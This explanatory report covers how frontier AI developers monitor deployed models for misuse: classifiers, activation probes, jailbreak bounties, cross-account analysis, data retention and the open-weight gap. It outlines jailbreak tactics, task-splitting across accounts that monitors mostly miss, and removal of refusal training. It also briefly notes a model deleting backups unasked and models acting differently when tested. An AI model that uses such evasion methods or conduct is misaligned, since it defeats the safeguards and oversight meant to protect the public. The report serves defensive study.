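# Monitoring Deployed Frontier AI Models for Misuse: Current Practice and the Design of a Public Process

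## What misuse monitoring is and which models it can reach

Misuse monitoring means watching how people use an AI model after its release in order to find and stop those who use it to cause harm. Specialists call this post-deployment monitoring, because deployment is when outsiders can first use a model. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, do most of this work themselves. They block some requests, keep records of conversations, investigate suspicious accounts and ban the abusers they catch. The harms they look for range from fraud and covert political campaigns to network break-ins and help with biological weapons.

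Misuse always involves a person misusing the model, such as someone who asks it for ransomware. If a model is asked to tidy a folder and also deletes the backups, the model itself is misbehaving, which researchers call misalignment. Banning an account stops a person but doesn't fix a fault in the model. Still, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, notes in its report on safeguards that the same detection methods can be used against both misuse and misalignment.

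Developers controlled access before they monitored use. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear of misuse. It then published larger and larger versions over nine months while researchers looked for signs of abuse. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) on its own machines and let programmers send requests over the internet. Programmers had to join a waiting list until November 2021, and OpenAI reviewed applications built on the model before they opened to the public.

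Reviewing applications one at a time was impractical for a chatbot open to anyone, so after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 the emphasis shifted to monitoring what people did with it. In February 2024 OpenAI published its first report on abusers it had found and banned. Drawing on two years of such cases, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that abusers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models for different stages of one operation. A single developer may therefore see only part of an operation, however carefully it monitors its own models.

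### From a request to an answer

When a user types a request, the company's servers add the conversation so far and any standing instructions, then pass the whole text to the model, which writes its answer a few characters at a time. Developers can place safeguards at every point in this process. Before anyone uses the model, they can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and they train the model to refuse certain requests. During the exchange, a classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts text into harmful and harmless, can check both the request and the answer. Access rules determine who gets an account and what that account may do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer that sees signs of misuse can block or alter the answer, end the session, pass the material to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, go to the police.

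Developers stack these layers because each one misses some misuse. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The comparison somewhat understates the risk, since an attacker can search for places where the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress in building layered systems but adds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

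In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that show how much can depend on the layers around a model. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to selected partners, at first mostly defenders of computer networks. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Both products went offline for a time after a US government order in June, in a dispute over a jailbreak.

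A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot has instructions never to give out the pancake recipe. It refuses a customer who asks for the recipe directly, but gives it to another who asks for a bedtime story in which a cook reads it aloud. The jailbreak is narrow if it works for little besides the pancake recipe, and universal if it also gets out nearly everything else the chatbot should keep back, such as the soup recipes and the staff rota. With a universal jailbreak, an attacker doesn't have to find a new trick for each step of an attack.

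Monitoring is a chain of steps, and a failure early on leaves the later ones with little to work on:

1. **Check.** Classifiers examine requests and answers as they pass.
2. **Store.** The company keeps conversations for a set time and searches them for patterns that no single message reveals.
3. **Investigate.** Analysts work out what the person behind an account was doing and, if they can, who it is.
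4. **Act.** The company bans accounts and repairs the safeguard that failed.
5. **Take in outside reports.** Researchers who find a jailbreak tell the company about it.
6. **Grade.** Someone judges how serious the weakness is, which depends largely on what it gives an attacker beyond the tools already available.
7. **Notify.** Users, other companies and governments learn what happened and what has changed.
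8. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to do so keeps the model running, restricts it or withdraws it.

Companies publicly describe parts of this chain. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in the work of one team: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The team gets leads from outside partners and open sources as well as from its own tools. Because the page covers only that team's work, it has no step for grading a weakness that an outsider reports or for deciding whether the model should stay available.

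### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

Developers and governments test models for misuse before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three methods. Automated tests give the model a fixed set of tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. One trial from March 2026 compared how novices with several leading models and novices with only internet search did on biosecurity tasks. Automated tests are broad and easy to repeat, but they don't capture well the back-and-forth of real misuse, in which a person tries something, fails and tries again.

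The testing of Fable 5 was small compared with the use a released model gets. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. A thousand people using a released model reach that total in about an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic concluded that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aimed instead to make them so slow and costly that it could notice an attacker before the method spread, which works only if somebody monitors the model after release.

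Attackers also learn from refusals and can find tricks that testers did not know about when they tested the model. They can rephrase a request, hide it in a different context, or split it into steps that each look innocent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they can also spread those steps over several accounts.

What a model can do also depends on the tools people build around it, and testers cannot try tools that nobody has written yet. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will. Two games in Anthropic's launch announcement show how much tools can matter and how their value changes from model to model. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, files for keeping notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as they improved the play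 of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Pokémon FireRed*, earlier Claude models struggled even with extra software to help them, while Fable 5 finished the game from the screen images alone.

Tests can also mislead for a reason that has more to do with misalignment than misuse. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two, according to AAP's February 2026 press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

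Testing still shows a developer roughly what a model could do if misused, and therefore which safeguards it needs at launch. But evidence of what people actually do with the model has to come from records of its use, and those are also incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues sort them into three types. Much of the data on where companies have built models into products comes from voluntary disclosure. Companies collect data on how people use those products inconsistently. The third type is reports of incidents and harm, and nobody is required to contribute to the main public databases of these.

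### What a developer can see

How much a developer can monitor depends on how the user reaches the model. The developer sees the most when people use its own app. There it has the user's account, usually some payment details, the full text of each conversation and the history of earlier ones, so an investigator can follow one person's activity over weeks.

When a developer offers its model through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, it still handles every request and answer but often can't identify the person behind them. For example, a homework app with 50,000 pupils may send all their questions through a single account. If one pupil tries to misuse the model, the developer can warn the app's owner or cut off the whole app, but it may have no way to tell that pupil from the others.

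When a cloud reseller offers a developer's model on its own platform, customers contract with the reseller, which may do part of the monitoring. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, the Frontier Model Forum reports that authorised Microsoft employees review content flagged by automated classifiers. The terms between the two companies determine what the developer learns, and those terms can change. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to require that all traffic be kept for 30 days, on other companies' platforms as well as its own.

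Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private machines, where the developer cannot see the requests. The developer can still monitor any version it hosts itself, but users who want to avoid monitoring can run their own copy. A company that keeps its weights closed controls every point of access and can add filters there, as AISI explains in a post on managing open-weight risks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* states that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the means to detect misuse, repair safeguards, remove users or withdraw the model.

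Refusal training does remain in a model's weights when they are released, but it is easy to undo or get around. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples was sometimes enough to undo it. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without further training, by asking again a few times.

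### What the limit means when open models are months behind

This blind spot matters more because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general capability scores on December 3, 2026 and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best public closed model. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page had put the average gap at four months.

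The lag in hacking ability looks somewhat longer. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Barry estimated six to seven months in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimates depend on the tests used. On short, separate hacking tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models four months older. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of a closed model from February. On long simulated attacks, AISI found a gap of nearly seven months, but it considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated attacks than short tasks.

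One of the simulations, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from June, got to step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, got to step 17 and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded company. The finding about safeguards applies more readily to real use. The testers switched off the separate safeguards that protect the public versions of the US models to measure what those models could do, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

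Moonshot then tried the main safeguard available to a developer of open weights, which is to change the model before release. In October it said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of publishing the weights, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. The model still had considerable hacking ability. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated December 8, it matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for selected partners in June. Just under five months later, from November 4, anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability on these tests.

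Researchers at Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from repairs that the browser's makers had written for flaws in it. These repairs are publicly visible for a while before users receive the update. If a criminal did the same on rented machines, the model's developer would have no record of it.

Monitoring closed models is useful even though it can annoy honest users and a determined attacker can wait a few months and download an equivalent model. During those months, defenders who already use the strongest closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. AISI also treats the gap as time to prepare. Monitoring may lengthen the gap a little. Some of Fable 5's classifiers are meant to detect people who collect its answers in bulk to train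 a competing model. Such training could pass near-frontier abilities on to models with no safeguards.

Keeping all weights closed would also have drawbacks. A hospital or laboratory can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a special task, and rely on it not to change suddenly. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. As long as developers keep publishing weights, monitoring can delay the misuse of a given capability and expose some of the people who attempt it early, but it cannot permanently prevent access to that capability.

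## Classifiers that check requests as they arrive

When a developer handles the traffic, monitoring starts while the user is waiting for an answer. A classifier scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system intervenes if the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless work. Better classifiers reduce this tradeoff, provided the company can afford to run them on every message.

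### What the classifier reads

Harmful material can enter a conversation through sources other than the user's latest message. On Anthropic's Fable models, the checks cover everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, text that someone else wrote on that page can therefore trigger a block.

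The answer needs checking too, because an innocent-looking request can lead to a dangerous answer. Waiting for the whole answer would be slow, so a streaming classifier updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer if the score gets too high. In Anthropic's early systems, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer by itself. A newer type, the exchange classifier, checks the answer together with the request, which can show whether "mix the two and leave overnight" is part of a recipe for bread or for poison.

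Developers can also check the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small formula that picks out patterns in these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. When training their probe, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would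 not count as harm.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model, and that probes may do worse on kinds of text that were not in their training data. A developer can instead prompt an ordinary language model to judge each message, which is quick to set up but costs the most to run.

### From Constitutional Classifiers to a two-stage check

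Anthropic's current method goes back to January 2025, when *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described how to train a classifier from a written list of rules, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and the researchers train the classifier on them. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate more examples.

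The two best-known results from that work come from different systems. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions do. A second system, tuned for everyday use, was tested with automated attacks and refused over 95 per cent of them, against 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real user traffic and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Because the human testers attacked the prototype, their results are weak evidence of how well the everyday system would resist them.

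Further testing found attacks that got past separate checks on the request and the answer, so Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers. These were harder to beat but cost 50 per cent more to run. To cut the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier examines everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. It can be oversensitive because anything it flags is only checked more closely.

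In the final version, a probe checks traffic first and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45.

Testers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

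| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a large amount of computation. The gain in security is less certain, because testers found only one vulnerability in that system. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

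The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but the previous-generation system in their table had a rate of only 0.073 per cent.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. This is encouraging, but the two-classifier version also withstood its bounty programme before experts outside the programme broke it, which required substantial effort and automated tools.

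### What Google and OpenAI document

Google DeepMind has tested a similar arrangement for hacking requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash with two thresholds. Requests scoring below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges the rest. This combination sent about 8 per cent of requests to the language model and had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

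On its own, the probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short requests. It missed about 9 per cent of plainly worded attacks and 42 per cent of attacks that another AI model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, missed 21 per cent of the disguised attacks at more than 10,000 times the cost. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. Their findings informed the probes that Google runs in its public Gemini products, but these error rates come from experiments that checked requests but not answers.

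When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead accepted many more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. This may be partly because Fable 5 is far better at hacking than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a missed attack could do more harm.

OpenAI's system also has two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that do. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Sorting by subject sends harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions, to the second classifier, but the first classifier only has to recognise the topic. Without error rates for OpenAI's system, it is impossible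 to tell which approach works better.

### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its first check catches 95 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. A second check then examines the flagged conversations and keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones.

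| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

After the first check, more than 99 flags in 100 are false. The second check removes nearly all of these false flags but misses nine more harmful conversations, so the two checks together miss 14 of the 100.

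The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so that the second is as accurate on conversations the first has flagged as on any others. This is optimistic, because both checks may wrongly flag a nurse's question about fatal doses for the same reason. If the second check kept 20 per cent of the false flags instead of 1 per cent, about 2,000 harmless conversations would remain, and only 4 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would remove none of the false flags.

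The 95 per cent is also an average over many attacks, and a real attacker won't pick one at random. Someone who finds a method that reliably gets past the first check will keep using it, and those conversations will never reach the second check.

Developers can reduce the overlap by combining different kinds of check. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did about which jailbreak attempts looked harmful. The probe and classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone.

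If their final system refused 0.05 per cent of 10 million conversations a day, it would refuse 5,000. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at most one refusal in 50 could be correct. The real share of harmful conversations could be quite different, but it would have to be many times higher for most refusals to be justified.

### What happens after a flag

With odds like these, a single flag better justifies a mild response than a ban. On the Fable models, a flag usually triggers a fallback, meaning a switch to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own apps, a label shows which model wrote the answer, and the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. As of Fable 5.2, flagged requests about biology go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. If users turn switching off, a flag pauses the conversation instead, and they can reword the message.

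Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, get a refusal with no fallback. Programmers who use the API also get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves. For biology and a few other categories, Anthropic charges for requests that it refuses before the answer begins. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Somebody who sends thousands of variations to find a gap has to pay for every attempt.

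For most users, a false alarm therefore means a somewhat weaker answer. It is a bigger problem for someone who chose the model for the kind of work it hands over, or for a programmer whose software stops halfway through a task.

Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than one, and a developer can pass them to a human reviewer. The live check can also use information about the account. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions work on using "account trust signals" to reduce false positives. A security firm with a long, clean record might then get an answer that a new account would not.

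### Fable 5's categories and its safety margin

Hacking is a hard subject for classifiers because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. A company that wants to secure its software has to look for flaws in it, and so does a criminal who wants to break in. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
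| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
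| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, studying malware to defend against it | Allow |

Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses, but Anthropic blocks them because it judges they help attackers much more than defenders. The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other models can do. As those models improve, many tools may become able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June, and the reason for blocking searches for it would disappear.

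Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold so that the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Because of the margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may unlock only harmless requests. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and a classifier that Anthropic retrained after the June order flagged routine coding even more often.

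Outside testers encountered the margin immediately. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collects their results from June. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8 per cent of its tasks. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions dropped from 93 to 56 per cent.

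These figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, because most people rarely ask about biology or hacking, while the tests contain many such questions. But an average over all users doesn't show how much the margin affected the minority who worked in those fields. A simple question could also trigger a downgrade. In the week of the launch, a journalist for Understanding AI triggered one by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?", though the same question soon got a normal answer (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*).

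### What the August biology update measured

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. Its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

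In August Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but much of virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

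The 85 per cent figure does not show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gave no miss rate. Fallbacks would become less frequent if the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but also if Anthropic had only raised the threshold, letting more of both through. The rewritten rules and retraining make a real improvement likely. Anthropic could show how large it was by running the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful requests and publishing both miss rates.

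Results from a later model, Fable 5.1, are some evidence that better classifiers can reduce the trade-off between a wider safety margin and more false positives. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin for cybersecurity because it was more capable at hacking, and still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

### What it costs to defeat four models' safeguards

Companies usually test their safeguards using their own methods, which makes the results hard to compare. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same test on four companies' models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and recombined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

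The researchers then tried the attacks on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped any attack that failed on more than half. They tried the rest on 24 requests and then on the full 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set in at least one subject.

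FAR.AI used the results to estimate how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The lower limit for the two strongest models comes from its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
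| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The gap between the models is far too large for grading errors to explain. FAR.AI's automated graders agreed with human judges on 89 per cent of a sample and were more likely to miss a successful attack than to count a failed one as successful. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal. Attackers blocked by one company can try another company's model, so strong safeguards on two models offer limited protection while a comparable model is this easy to break.

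The dollar figures are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay, since most attackers don't have FAR.AI's toolkit. The zeros also call for caution because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and they tested each company's defences as a whole, so the results can't show how much the classifiers contributed. FAR.AI had also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers before, which may have given Anthropic a chance to fix some of the weaknesses that FAR.AI's testers look for.

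FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when it still blocked almost all biology requests, so the result doesn't show how well the narrower August classifier resists the same attacks.

FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on the test. To meet it, a model must withstand the known jailbreaks in the set, using defences that other developers have already published and deployed. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors can already stop, though a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. A common standard is useful because, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to compare safeguards against biological misuse. However, FAR.AI scores only responses to harmful requests, so a developer could score well by blocking whole subjects. Adding harmless requests from students,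 doctors and security staff would reveal such overblocking.

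## Stored records and patterns across accounts

A live classifier judges one conversation at a time, so it can miss misuse spread across many conversations that each look harmless. To find such misuse, a developer has to compare records of past conversations. This offline monitoring usually finds misuse only after it has happened, and it requires the developer to store what people told the model.

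### Misuse that no single request reveals

Someone who asks a model to click a button on a web page may be testing their own website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake visits. The request looks the same in both cases, and a reviewer can identify the click farm only by seeing the thousands of other clicks.

Attackers who split a project into harmless-looking requests don't need a jailbreak, because no single request gives grounds for refusal. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this method helped attackers more with biology questions than with hacking.

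Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested splitting a harmful task across accounts. A weak open-weight model divided hacking exercises into ordinary-sounding engineering tasks and gave them to fresh copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.2. The weak model solved none of the exercises alone and 37 to 40 per cent with this help. At a modest false-positive rate, a standard monitor, which was a small general-purpose model with a prompt, caught nearly every project that stayed within one conversation but only about 20 per cent of those spread over accounts. A purpose-built classifier might do better, but it would still examine only one part at a time.

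Sometimes no single company has records of the whole operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people who chatted with at least 25,000 real ones. Another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

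### What Anthropic and OpenAI store

By default, OpenAI keeps API requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't accept this, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention, under which they don't keep requests and answers after processing them. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models with written notice.

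| Arrangement | What the developer keeps | Human review by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Requests and answers, up to 30 days | Possible |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nothing, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Only of those images |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Category and severity of alerts; the customer controls storage of the content | Only of content the customer chooses to share, and of those images |
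| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Yes |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models, default | Requests and answers, at least 30 days | Only through controlled access, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts | Not required; the customer's staff review flags |

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read the stored conversations on its Fable and Mythos models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. At OpenAI, reviewers of flagged activity also look at the surrounding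 conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated flag may not show what the user intended.

### The 30-day rule for Fable 5

Anthropic introduced its rule with Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Consumer plans already had a retention period, so the change affected businesses with zero-retention contracts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode those contracts for all traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. Those customers could keep zero retention only by staying on older models.

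Anthropic's reason was that some attacks only show up across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through, and a system that keeps no record of earlier attempts can't detect the series. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that stored data lets the company study jailbreaks and repair the safeguards. The same statement admits that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

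Competition soon added to the drawbacks of requiring data retention. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems search for patterns across a customer's interactions while OpenAI's staff see only what type of activity raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' policies. Less than three months after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic dropped its retention requirement in response to what CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called enterprise pushback.

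Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Fable 5.2 from November, still gives 30 days as the default retention period, so the headline overstates the change. But eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention while they wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. That system automatically checks a rolling window of traffic, which the customer can store in its own cloud account, and sends any flags to the customer.

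Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions stolen credentials as one reason to monitor across sessions. The design suits that threat well, because a bank that learns of strange activity on its account would want to stop it. The design is much weaker when the customer is the abuser, since that customer would receive the warnings. Under OpenAI's system, the company itself receives the alert category and can act on it. With either system, an attack spread over several customers would probably be harder to reconstruct, because each customer's records are stored separately. Until Anthropic's new system is ready, the exempted traffic on the Fable models gets live checks but no later search of stored conversations.

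### From conversations to a list for reviewers

Stored conversations are useful only if someone can search them, and a large developer has far too many for people to read. Anthropic began using hierarchical summarisation when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* in February 2025.

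A language model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened as a result and details such as the language used. Hundreds of summaries fit into one prompt, so the model can then combine them, usually all those from one user, into a report. The report describes the kinds of use, assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusions. The level of harm determines which reports go to staff. If staff agree that a report looks worrying, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others before they warn or ban anyone.

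Staff rated 96 per cent of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to judge harm, and 98 per cent complete enough. Reviewers start from the reports on whole accounts. Sumers and colleagues found these reports highly reliable in practice but gave no comparable figures for them. The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not mentioned.

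Anthropic uses *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to find groups of accounts that behave alike. Clio also begins with short summaries. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the summaries whose embeddings are close together. A model then titles each group and arranges the groups under broader headings.

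Clio reconstructed the known topic categories of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, 10 million would cost about $4,900, so expense is not a serious obstacle to searching stored records.

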